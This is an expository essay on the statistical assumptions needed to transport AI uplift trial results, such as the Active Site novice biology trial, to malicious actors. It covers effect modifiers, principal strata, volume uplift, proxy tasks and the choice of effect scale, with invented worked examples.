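# Identification assumptions for transporting AI uplift trial effects to malicious actors

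## What uplift trials measure and whom they leave out

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to attempt a task relevant to misuse with or without AI access. The "uplift" is the improvement the AI causes. Companies and governments use the results when deciding whether to release a model and how tightly to guard it, since a model that helps an untrained person make a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards than one that adds nothing beyond what a search engine provides.

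The participants in uplift trials are volunteers, often students. Risk assessors are concerned with attackers, people who would use AI to cause serious harm, but researchers cannot enrol them. Any claim about attackers that rests on an uplift trial therefore involves *transport*, the use of a trial result to infer an effect in a population that supplied none of the participants. Statisticians have worked out the assumptions needed for this inference to be valid, which they call identification assumptions. They did much of this work with medical trials in mind.

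### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial on hands-on biology ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, under the research nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with the laboratory work involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks modelled that work with low-risk materials.

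The trial recruited 153 adults through advertisements at local universities, on social media and at community events. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, on devices that blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use the mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous requests) switched off.

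The main outcome was completion of three core tasks out of five. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large reduction in success about as well as a doubling. Two more successes in the AI arm would have given it the higher rate. Active Site noted in its own summary that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

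Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also fitted a post hoc statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that success on a "typical" task of this kind would be 1.42 times as high with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The 1.42 figure is a prediction for a hypothetical new task and new participants, not a correction of the headline comparison. The model assumes the new participants resemble those who enrolled, so the estimate is no more informative about attackers than the raw counts are.

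### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Let $A=1$ if a person has AI access and $A=0$ if not, and let $Y=1$ if the person completes the task and $Y=0$ if not. Every participant has two *potential outcomes*. $Y^1$ is the outcome they would have with AI access, and $Y^0$ is the outcome they would have without it. The effect of AI on that person is $Y^1 - Y^0$. Nobody can observe this effect, because nobody goes through the same eight weeks both with and without AI.

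The average of these effects is a different matter. Let $R=1$ mark trial volunteers and $R=0$ attackers. Random assignment makes each arm a chance selection from the same pool of volunteers, so the people who received AI do not differ systematically from those who did not. It follows that

$$E[Y \mid A=1, R=1] = E[Y^1 \mid A=1, R=1] = E[Y^1 \mid R=1].$$

The left-hand equality holds because a person with AI access displays their $Y^1$. The right-hand one holds because a coin, and not the person's ability, decided who got access. The same reasoning applies to the internet arm, and subtraction gives

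$$E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid R=1] = E[Y \mid A=1, R=1] - E[Y \mid A=0, R=1].$$

In the Active Site trial the estimate of this quantity is 5.2% minus 6.6%, or about −1.4 percentage points.

A randomized trial gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, a theorem that Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call remarkable for how little it requires. Researchers do not need to know what else causes success, and the effect can vary from person to person in any way. The theorem holds only because the mean of a set of differences equals the difference of the means. Medians do not have this property, so a trial alone does not reveal the median effect. The estimate is also correct only on average, over many hypothetical repetitions of the random assignment with the same people, so the estimate from a single trial can be far from the true average effect.

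An average also conceals a good deal. For an outcome that is simply success or failure,

$$E[Y^1 - Y^0] = P(Y^1=1, Y^0=0) - P(Y^1=0, Y^0=1),$$

which is the share of people who succeed only with AI, minus the share who succeed only without it. An effect near zero could mean that AI changed nothing for anyone, or that it rescued some people and misled as many others. The possibility of misleading is a live one here. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. How many people would have done better without that advice is unknown, and the trial's success rates cannot reveal it.

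The effect is also specific to a particular treatment and task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that later trials could show more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This does not contradict the laboratory result, because the two results are effects on different outcomes $Y$.

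### An average over the people who enrolled

Most of the difficulty with attackers comes from the condition $R=1$ in the formulas. When the statistician Jerzy Neyman proved in 1923 that the difference in means is unbiased, he treated the potential outcomes as fixed numbers belonging to the units in the experiment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the proof with only the assignment being random, so the average is taken only over those units.

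Extending a trial's result to a wider population by the same kind of argument requires random sampling as well as random assignment. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) describes the standard extension, which assumes that the participants are a random sample from the population of interest. Uplift trials randomly assign participants to get AI or not, but they do not select the participants at random. They use a convenience sample, a group that researchers chose because they could get it. Medical trials generally lack random sampling too. Msaouel, Lee and Thall argue in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) that it is virtually impossible in the clinic, where patients join as they arrive.

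*Internal validity* is the extent to which the assumptions behind a causal conclusion hold within the study itself. It would be weakened if participants in the internet arm secretly used AI, for example. Four of the 76 reported occasional use, but excluding them did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions. *External validity* is the extent to which an internally valid effect carries over to other people, settings and outcomes. Randomisation greatly strengthens internal validity but does nothing for external validity.

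Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) give both definitions in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, which also provides the best evidence on how uplift researchers find participants. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 separate studies, all but one of them randomised. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies aimed, at least in part, to assess whether AI could enable worst-case misuse by an attacker. Recruitment was mostly by convenience, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

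The practitioners described two recruitment problems, only one of which a bigger budget would fix. One practitioner studying legal work enrolled law students because practising lawyers cost too much. In many security studies, however, researchers could not recruit the population of greatest interest at any price, so they used students, professionals or subject experts as stand-ins. Paskov and colleagues note that the motivations, incentives and constraints of these stand-ins differ systematically from those of real adversaries. Only sixteen practitioners were interviewed, nearly all based in the United States, and three of the studies they discussed will probably never be published. But the point about attackers hardly depends on the sample size, since further interviews would be unlikely to find a practitioner who had recruited any.

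None of this shows whether results from volunteers are too high or too low. In an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a senior author on the Active Site trial wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. One reason to suspect an underestimate is that a trial measures the model and its users together, and many participants may be slow to learn how to use the model well.

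### Effect modifiers

A difference between volunteers and attackers does not by itself make the trial result wrong for attackers. It has to be a difference in something that changes how much AI helps. An *effect modifier* is a characteristic across whose values the effect of AI access differs on the chosen scale. In symbols, a two-valued characteristic $U$ is an effect modifier on the difference scale if

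$$E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid U=1] \neq E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid U=0].$$

A trait can predict success without changing the effect of AI. If experienced people succeed 50% of the time without AI and 53% with it, while beginners go from 10% to 13%, experience strongly predicts success, but the effect is three percentage points for both groups. A trial with too many beginners would still give the right difference. Whether a trait modifies the effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. If AI raises success from 2% to 4% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another, the difference varies by group, but the ratio is two in both.

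When an effect modifier is more or less common in the trial than in the target population, the average effects will generally differ. *Variable selection when estimating effects in external target populations* illustrates this with the blood thinner warfarin. If diabetes changes the drug's effect on stroke risk, a trial with a higher proportion of diabetics than the target population will misestimate the average effect in that population. Self-selection can produce the same mismatch. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* describes a hypothetical study of smoking and gum disease that enrols only people who see a dentist regularly. If smoking does most damage where oral hygiene is poor, the study will understate the harm in the wider population because it includes few people with poor hygiene.

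### Why a larger trial does not settle the matter

After a result of 4 against 5 completions, recruiting more participants of the same kind would narrow the interval around the effect among volunteers. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

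This is a problem of *estimation*, which concerns how closely a finite sample can approach a quantity that the design can reveal. *Identification* comes first. A quantity is identified if the assumptions and the full distributions of the available data together fix a single value for it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated the two problems in 1949 by supposing that the researcher already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if from an infinite sample, and asking what would still be in doubt. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that only better data, rather than more data, can resolve what remains. *A general theory of identification* (2020) points out that a quantity can be identifiable and still hard to estimate precisely, which describes the effect among Active Site's volunteers fairly well. Identification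 also depends on the target. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) ties it to a specified quantity, data distribution and set of assumptions, so the same trial can identify the effect for volunteers but not for attackers.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose some people are careful and check an AI's advice before acting on it, while everyone else follows the advice without checking it. The trial does not record who is careful. Careful people make up 10% of volunteers and 80% of attackers. Without AI, everyone has a 10% chance of success. The table gives success rates without and with AI under two hypotheses about how AI helps.

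| Hypothesis | Careful people | Everyone else | Volunteers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps everyone a little | 10% → 13% | 10% → 13% | 10% → 13% | 10% → 13% |
| AI helps only careful people | 10% → 40% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 13% | 10% → 34% |

The volunteers' column is the same in both rows. If AI helps only careful people, the volunteers' success rate with AI is $0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 13\%$, the same as if AI raised everyone's success rate by 3 points. The attackers' success rate in that case is $0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 34\%$. So the effect among attackers is either 3 points or 24, and the trial data fit both equally well.

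Enlarging the trial would narrow the 95% interval around the 3-point effect whichever hypothesis is true. With 76 people in each arm, the interval would run from roughly −7 to +13. With 7,600 in each arm it would run from about 2 to 4, and with 760,000 from about 2.9 to 3.1. If AI helps only careful people, the estimate from even the largest of these trials would be wrong for attackers by a factor of eight.

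A better trial would record which volunteers are careful. It could then distinguish between the hypotheses by showing whether careful volunteers gain 30 points and the rest gain none, or both groups gain three. To apply the result to attackers, an assessor would still need to know what share of attackers are careful, which no trial of volunteers can measure. The assessor would also have to assume that careful attackers gain as much from AI as careful volunteers do.

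## Defining the effect among attackers

"The effect of AI on attackers" can mean several different quantities, and a trial can be informative about one of them while revealing nothing about another. The exact quantity an assessor wants is the *estimand*. In the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US drug regulator advises companies to settle the estimand before they design a trial. They do so by specifying the population, the treatments under comparison, the outcome recorded for each person, and the summary that compares the groups. For AI misuse, that means deciding which attackers, which comparison, which outcome and which scale. An assessor can then write the target as

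$$E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid R=0],$$

the average difference that AI access makes to attackers' outcomes.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, use the term *target difference* for the gap between such a target and the effect that a study measures. Even an unbiased trial can have this gap.

### Which attackers, and on what scale

Attackers range from hobbyists to state agencies, and AI may not help them equally. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack across that range and found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker or stronger attackers more. This is weak evidence about real attackers because the inputs were judgements by experts and by language models acting as experts, but it does not support treating attackers as one group.

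Even within a fixed group of attackers, the average effect per person differs from the average effect per attempt. Suppose 90 attackers make one attempt each, and AI raises their chance of success by one percentage point. Another 10 attackers make ten attempts each, and AI raises their chance of success by five points per attempt. The average gain is 1.4 points per attacker but 3.1 points per attempt. An assessor who wants to predict the number of successful attacks needs the average per attempt.

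The effect also depends on the date. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, once they have learned to use it. These are effects in different populations, even if the same people belong to both.

The same effect can look modest or large depending on the scale used to express it. On the cell culture task in the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded. The effect can be expressed as a difference of 13.5 percentage points, a ratio of 1.25, or an odds ratio of about 1.8. Calculating the number of additional successes from a ratio also requires the success rate without AI. The choice of scale also determines which assumption is needed to apply the result to attackers.

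### When AI changes who attempts an attack

Trial organisers give every volunteer the task, but malicious actors decide for themselves whether to attempt an attack, and access to AI may affect that decision. Let $D=1$ if a person attempts an attack and $D=0$ if not. Like the outcome, $D$ has two potential values, $D^1$ with AI access and $D^0$ without it. Together, these values sort people into four groups.

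| Group | Attempts with AI ($D^1$) | Attempts without AI ($D^0$) | Has a success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt either way | Yes | Yes | With and without AI |
| Drawn in by AI | Yes | No | Only with AI |
| Attempt only without AI | No | Yes | Only without AI |
| Never attempt | No | No | Neither |

The third group could include someone who would have gone ahead if a chatbot had not convinced them that their plan was hopeless or led them astray early on.

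Statisticians call these groups *principal strata*. A person's group depends on how they would respond both with and without AI access, so having access cannot move them to another group. The idea is most familiar from medical trials in which some patients die before researchers can measure the outcome. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) describes the same four groups for survival and notes that a treatment effect on the later outcome is defined only for patients who would survive under either treatment.

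Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives a hypothetical example of how comparing survivors can mislead. A drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. Surviving patients who took it have an average quality-of-life score of 700, against 750 for survivors who did not, so the drug appears to reduce quality of life. But among patients who would survive with or without the drug, it raises the score from 700 to 900. The comparison misleads because the two groups of survivors contain different kinds of patients. Two-thirds of the treated survivors are frail patients whom the drug kept alive, and their average score of 600 lowers the average for the whole group.

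Attempts create the same problem. For someone who would attempt either way, $Y^1 - Y^0$ compares two attempts by the same person. For someone drawn in by AI, there is no attempt without AI, so there is no success rate per attempt to subtract. The effect of AI on success given an attempt is therefore

$$E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid D^1=1, D^0=1].$$

The target $E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid R=0]$ has a clear meaning if $R=0$ marks attackers who would attempt an attack with or without AI, but not if it marks everyone who attempts an attack once AI is available.

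Suppose 100 people would each attempt one attack with or without AI, and AI raises their chance of success from 4% to 6%. AI also leads another 300 people to attempt attacks, which succeed 1% of the time, and it deters nobody.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the 100 who attempt either way | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Number of attempts | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| Expected successes | 4 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 2.25 |
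| Successes per attempt | 4% | 2.25% | 0.56 |

In this example, AI raises the expected number of successful attacks from 4 to 9, while the success rate per attempt falls by almost half. An analyst who looked only at the success rate of recorded attacks would conclude that AI was hindering attackers, even though it makes none of them less likely to succeed.

The general expression, with $N_{11}$ people who attempt either way, $N_{10}$ drawn in and $N_{01}$ who attempt only without AI, is

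$$\begin{aligned}\text{extra successes} ={}& N_{11}\,E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid D^1=1, D^0=1] \\ &+ N_{10}\,E[Y^1 \mid D^1=1, D^0=0] \\ &- N_{01}\,E[Y^0 \mid D^1=0, D^0=1].\end{aligned}$$

In the example this is $100 \times 2\% + 300 \times 1\% - 0 = 5$. An uplift trial estimates a difference between two success rates, and only the first term contains such a difference. Even if the trial result transfers perfectly to attackers, it accounts for only 2 of the 5 extra successes.

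The other 3 successful attacks depend on how many people AI draws in and how often they succeed with it. Their success rate without AI is irrelevant, because without AI they would not have tried. Suppose they would succeed 1% of the time with or without AI, if made to try. A trial on people exactly like them would show no uplift, yet AI would still be responsible for the 3 attacks. The success rate in the trial's AI arm would help estimate these attacks, but the difference between the arms would not.

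### Whether anyone can learn the size of each group

We cannot observe which group a person belongs to, because someone who attacks with AI might or might not have attacked without it. García Meixide and Ríos Insua point out that even randomisation reveals only the share of people who respond under each condition, not how each person would respond under both. If researchers knew that 100 people would attempt an attack without AI and 400 would with it, the number who would attempt one either way could be anything from 0 to 100. It would be exactly 100 under the assumption that AI deters nobody, which Rubin calls the "no-defier" assumption. Assessors do not have even those two totals, because nobody randomises AI access among potential attackers and counts who attacks.

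Some statisticians object to estimands of this kind altogether. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises the concern that the effect applies to an unknown subset of people, and that the effect's role in decisions is unclear when that subset is small. This objection matters here because, if AI draws in far more people than would have attacked anyway, the effect among the latter is a minor part of the risk. That effect is still worth defining because it is the part of the risk that a trial can inform.

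An alternative is to redefine the outcome so that anyone who makes no attempt counts as not succeeding, which the FDA calls a *composite variable* strategy. Rubin resists doing the same for quality of life, because scoring death requires deciding how bad a life must be before death is preferable. This problem does not arise for attacks, because an attack that nobody attempts cannot succeed. The total of 5 extra successes is a composite effect. It is the better target for most policy purposes, but a trial that gives everyone the task cannot measure it.

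The problem can also arise inside a trial. Participants in the Active Site trial had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so comparing success rates only among those who reached virus production would mean comparing different sets of people in the two arms. Hong and colleagues avoid this in their main analysis by keeping everyone in the denominator and treating dropouts as failures. When they limit the cell culture results to participants with good attendance, the gap between the arms widens from 13.5 to 17.2 points. AI could have affected who kept attending, which is the kind of selection the FDA warns about. Attendance was nearly equal (64 people in each arm), which makes a large distortion less likely but does not show that the same kinds of people stayed.

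### Volume uplift

Risk modellers account for the extra attempts with a separate term. Murray and colleagues build each of their cyberattack models from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They define *efficacy uplift* as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attempts per attacker with AI} \times \text{attackers with AI}}{\text{attempts per attacker without AI} \times \text{attackers without AI}}.$$

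In the worked example, volume uplift is $400/100 = 4$. Multiplying it by 0.5625, the factor by which success per attempt changes, gives 2.25, the correct ratio of 9 successes to 4.

A modeller who combines efficacy uplift from a trial with an estimate of volume needs a separate success rate for the newcomers. In the example, a trial that transferred perfectly would give an uplift of 1.5. Multiplying this by the fourfold increase in volume gives $4 \times 1.5 = 6$, which implies 24 successful attacks instead of 9, because it assigns the 300 newcomers the 6% success rate of people who would have attacked anyway.

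Volume uplift also includes both attacks by newcomers and more frequent attempts by existing attackers. A trial can capture some of the benefit of repeated attempts by existing attackers if it measures success within a fixed period. The Active Site trial, for instance, allowed unlimited attempts at each task over eight weeks, but it could not capture the arrival of new attackers.

There is much less evidence on volume than on success rates. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of the nine scenarios and used language models as simulated experts for the rest. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. In the scenario both groups assessed, the language models' estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions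 on the exact numbers.

A ratio is also undefined when nobody would attempt the attack without AI, because its denominator is zero. Murray and colleagues note this problem for new types of attack, where a modeller has to estimate an absolute number of attempts. In terms of the groups above, AI has drawn in everyone who attacks, so the effect on success given an attempt is undefined for all of them, but the number of extra successes is still well defined.

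### What attackers would use instead

The control arm defines $Y^0$. In the Active Site trial, the control arm ($A=0$) could use the internet but not the AI summaries that search engines display. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared a chatbot plus the internet with the internet alone.

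Few attackers have to choose between a new model and the internet alone. If a company withholds the model, an attacker can turn to an older one, to a model that anyone can download, or to a knowledgeable accomplice. Suppose attackers succeed 4% of the time with the internet alone, 5% with the AI they already have, and 6% with the new model. A trial with an internet-only control would find an uplift of two percentage points, but withholding the model would lower the success rate by only one. If existing models instead gave bad advice that lowered success to 3%, the trial would underestimate the effect, because the new model would add three points.

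An internet-only control suits the question of how much AI as a whole has raised the risk. Murray and colleagues ask a question of this kind, with a baseline in which attackers have no AI or AI too weak to matter. Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a cumulative increase, a danger that a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues likened to boiling a frog. Five releases that each add one percentage point would all look minor but would together take attackers from 4% to 9%. A trial with a third arm, in which participants use models already available, could estimate both the total effect and the new model's addition.

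### Proxy tasks

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they measure success at a *proxy task* that resembles part of one. Active Site gave participants an equipped laboratory, did not require them to obtain materials or set up, and had them do the steps as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show whether participants could complete a whole project on their own. Proxies also cover only some of the routes to an attack. As one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

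If an attack requires both the proxy task and some remaining steps, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{proxy task}) \times P(\text{remaining steps} \mid \text{proxy task}).$$

The same trial result can fit different effects on the chance of a successful attack, depending on what happens in the steps after the proxy task. Suppose AI raises success at the proxy task from 10% to 20%, and that without AI the remaining steps succeed 5% of the time. If AI makes no difference to those steps, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.5% to 1%. It doubles, as success at the proxy task did, but the increase is half a percentage point instead of ten points. If AI also doubles success at the remaining steps, the chance quadruples to 2%. If everyone who passes the proxy task only because of AI fails at a later step, the chance stays at 0.5%.

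Medical researchers face this problem when they use a *surrogate outcome*, such as a blood test, in place of survival. García Meixide and Ríos Insua set out two assumptions that would justify this substitution. First, among people with the same surrogate result and the same measured characteristics, the treatment must make no further difference to the real outcome. Second, the relation between the surrogate and the real outcome must be the same in the trial as in the data used to establish it. Uplift trials could easily violate the first assumption. For example, an attacker might be able to do the laboratory work with or without AI, but need AI to obtain the materials. Checking the second assumption requires data on both the surrogate and the real outcome. Such data would be hard to obtain for biological attacks, because they are rare and nobody measures the perpetrators' laboratory performance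 beforehand.

The choice of proxy can matter more than the choice of participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts novices' fourfold gain on computer-based problems with the Active Site result and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. If an attack needs both, and nearly all attempts fail at the physical work, even a fourfold improvement in analysis would add few successful attacks.

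## Conditional exchangeability between volunteers and attackers

An assessor who knows how much AI helps each kind of volunteer, and how common each kind is among attackers, can estimate the average effect for attackers. The calculation assumes that AI would help attackers as much, on average, as it helps volunteers with the same measured characteristics $X$, such as laboratory training. Statisticians call this assumption *conditional exchangeability*.

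The assumption is demanding because it covers every difference between volunteers and attackers that $X$ leaves out. Active Site, for example, paid its volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, whereas attackers work for other reasons. The assumption holds only if such differences do not change the average results of people with the same $X$.

### The five conditions

Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list five conditions that together are enough to determine the average outcome in a target population under each treatment. With $a$ standing for either 1 (AI access) or 0 (no access), they are:

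1. *Consistency.* A person with access level $a$ displays the potential outcome $Y^a$.
2. *Exchangeability over treatment.* Among volunteers with the same $X$, those assigned to arm $a$ have the same average $Y^a$ as everyone else: $E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=1, A=a] = E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=1]$.
3. *Positivity of treatment.* Every kind of volunteer had some chance of being in each arm: $P(A=a \mid X=x, R=1) > 0$.
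4. *Exchangeability over participation.* Volunteers and attackers with the same $X$ have the same average potential outcomes: $E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=1] = E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=0]$.
5. *Positivity of participation.* Every kind of attacker, as described by $X$, could also appear in the trial: $P(R=1 \mid X=x) > 0$ for every $x$ found among attackers.

Random assignment supports both conditions about treatment, because chance decides who gets access and everyone could be assigned to either arm. Consistency requires a clearly defined treatment, which a trial protocol can provide. It also requires that being in a trial not affect the outcome except through the assigned treatment (no trial engagement effect). Randomisation cannot guarantee this, since both arms are in the trial.

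Whether the two conditions about participation hold is a matter of judgement. Dahabreh and colleagues describe exchangeability over participation as a strong, untestable assumption, and say that positivity of participation is hard to verify from data.

### From the conditions to a weighted average

The conditions lead to a formula for the effect among attackers in a few steps. The attackers' average outcome is the average within each group defined by $X$, weighted by the share of attackers in that group. This is arithmetic and needs no assumption:

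$$E[Y^a \mid R=0] = \sum_x E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=0]\,P(X=x \mid R=0).$$

Exchangeability over participation allows volunteers to replace attackers within each group, and positivity of participation ensures that the trial could include such volunteers:

$$= \sum_x E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=1]\,P(X=x \mid R=0).$$

Exchangeability over treatment allows the volunteers in arm $a$ to represent all volunteers in their group, and positivity of treatment ensures that arm $a$ could include some of them:

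$$= \sum_x E[Y^a \mid X=x, R=1, A=a]\,P(X=x \mid R=0).$$

Consistency replaces the potential outcome with the outcome that researchers observed:

$$= \sum_x E[Y \mid X=x, R=1, A=a]\,P(X=x \mid R=0).$$

Subtracting the result for $a=0$ from the result for $a=1$ gives the effect among attackers:

$$E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid R=0] = \sum_x \Delta(x)\,P(X=x \mid R=0),$$

where $\Delta(x) = E[Y \mid X=x, R=1, A=1] - E[Y \mid X=x, R=1, A=0]$ is the difference between the trial's arms among volunteers with $X=x$. The trial supplies $\Delta(x)$, but the weights $P(X=x \mid R=0)$ have to come from somewhere else.

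Take an invented example in which 80% of volunteers but only 40% of attackers are untrained.

| | Untrained | Trained | All volunteers | All attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 5% | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Success with AI | 8% | 35% | 13.4% | 24.2% |
| Effect, in percentage points | 3 | 15 | 5.4 | 10.2 |

The trial's average effect is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 15 = 5.4$ points. With the attackers' weights, the average is $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 15 = 10.2$ points, nearly twice as large, although AI helps a given kind of person by the same amount in both populations.

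An analyst can get the same answer by reweighting the volunteers, counting each untrained volunteer as half a person ($40/80$) and each trained volunteer as three ($60/20$). The result can therefore depend heavily on a few people. In a trial with 76 people in each arm, about 15 per arm would be trained, and they would account for 9 of the 10.2 points. The 95% interval for the effect among trained volunteers alone would extend about 31 points on either side of the estimate.

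Positivity of participation would fail in this example if the trial had excluded trained people, as Active Site's did by admitting only novices. A larger trial under the same rules would still have no participants from whom to estimate the effect among experienced attackers. An assessor could narrow the target to inexperienced attackers or use a statistical model to extrapolate from novices, but the extrapolated estimate would rest on the model's assumptions. Some eligibility rules don't cause this problem, because positivity applies only to the characteristics that exchangeability requires. For example, Active Site's trial also required people to attend sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but an assessor can leave location out of $X$ if they believe it has no bearing on the results once other characteristics are taken into account.

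### Four versions of exchangeability

The condition in the list equates averages, but statisticians also use stronger and weaker versions. For people with a given value of $X$, let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the volunteers' average outcomes without and with AI, and let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the same averages for attackers, the target population.

| Version | What volunteers and attackers with the same $X$ share |
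|---|---|
| Whole distribution | The full distribution of potential outcomes |
| Mean | Both averages: $t_0 = v_0$ and $t_1 = v_1$ |
| Difference | The gap between the averages: $t_1 - t_0 = v_1 - v_0$ |
| Ratio | The ratio of the averages: $t_1/t_0 = v_1/v_0$ |

The whole-distribution version implies the mean version, since populations with the same distribution have the same average. The mean version implies both the difference and the ratio versions, because equal averages give equal differences and equal ratios. None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither the difference version nor the ratio version implies the other.

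Assuming that attackers and volunteers share whole distributions, rather than just means, matters more for some outcomes than for others. If $Y$ is simply success or failure, the success rate fixes the distribution of each potential outcome. The stronger assumption then adds only a claim about the joint distribution of $Y^0$ and $Y^1$, such as how many people succeed only with AI and how many only without it, which the average effect does not require. It adds more when the outcome is time to success, because the mean does not fix the distribution. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Attackers could have the same average times as volunteers and still be more likely to finish within a week, if their times varied more.

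An assessor needs only the difference version to calculate the average effect among attackers. In the derivation, volunteers' differences replace attackers' differences directly, and the final formula is the same. This weaker assumption lets the assessor estimate the difference between the attackers' success rates, but not the rates themselves. Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis*, call this version "exchangeability in measure" and note that causal graphs alone cannot verify it, because it can hold when the independence relations that a graph expresses do not.

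A weaker version can also require fewer characteristics in $X$. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline. High blood pressure changes how much the programme reduces the risk, while a gene variant changes the risk by the same amount in both arms. Both are more common in one population than in the other. Adjusting for blood pressure alone gives the correct risk difference in the target population, but estimating the risk ratio or the risk in each arm also requires adjusting for the gene variant.

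It is hard to know which characteristics can be left out, because that depends on how each one combines with the treatment to produce the outcome. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that assumptions about this may be difficult to justify. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend including as many predictors of the outcome as possible, even when estimating only the difference.

### How the answer depends on the scale

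Suppose that attackers are half as likely as similar volunteers to succeed without AI. Then 2.5% of untrained attackers and 10% of trained attackers succeed without it, so the mean version is false. Under the difference version, AI still adds 3 percentage points for the untrained and 15 for the trained, and the average effect remains 10.2 points. Under the ratio version, AI multiplies success by 1.6 among the untrained and by 1.75 among the trained, as it did in the trial. Attackers' success rates then rise to 4% and 17.5%, and the average effect is $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 7.5 = 5.1$ points.

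The two versions disagree for a general reason. If the difference version holds, $t_1 = t_0 + v_1 - v_0$. If the ratio version holds, $t_1 = t_0 v_1 / v_0$. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

$$(v_1 - v_0)\left(1 - \frac{t_0}{v_0}\right) = 0.$$

One of the two factors must be zero, so either $v_1 = v_0$ and AI has no average effect in that group, or $t_0 = v_0$ and volunteers and attackers have the same baseline. If the baselines match, the success rates with AI also match, and the stronger mean version is true. Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022), in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions*, prove this result and conclude that researchers should treat the two assumptions as largely incompatible. An assessor who thinks that attackers have a different baseline and that AI has some effect must therefore choose between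 the two assumptions.

The effect can also be expressed on other scales. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) lists formulas that convert a baseline and an effect measure into a success rate under treatment. The results below come from applying four of them to the attackers' halved baselines.

| Measure carried over from the trial | Untrained attackers with AI | Trained attackers with AI | Average effect, in points |
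|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 4.0% | 17.5% | 5.1 |
| Odds ratio | 4.1% | 19.3% | 6.2 |
| Difference | 5.5% | 25.0% | 10.2 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 5.6% | 26.9% | 11.4 |

All four rows use the same trial results and the same mix of attackers. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026), which is about comparing medical treatments, also concludes that whether an effect carries over directly depends on the scale on which characteristics modify it.

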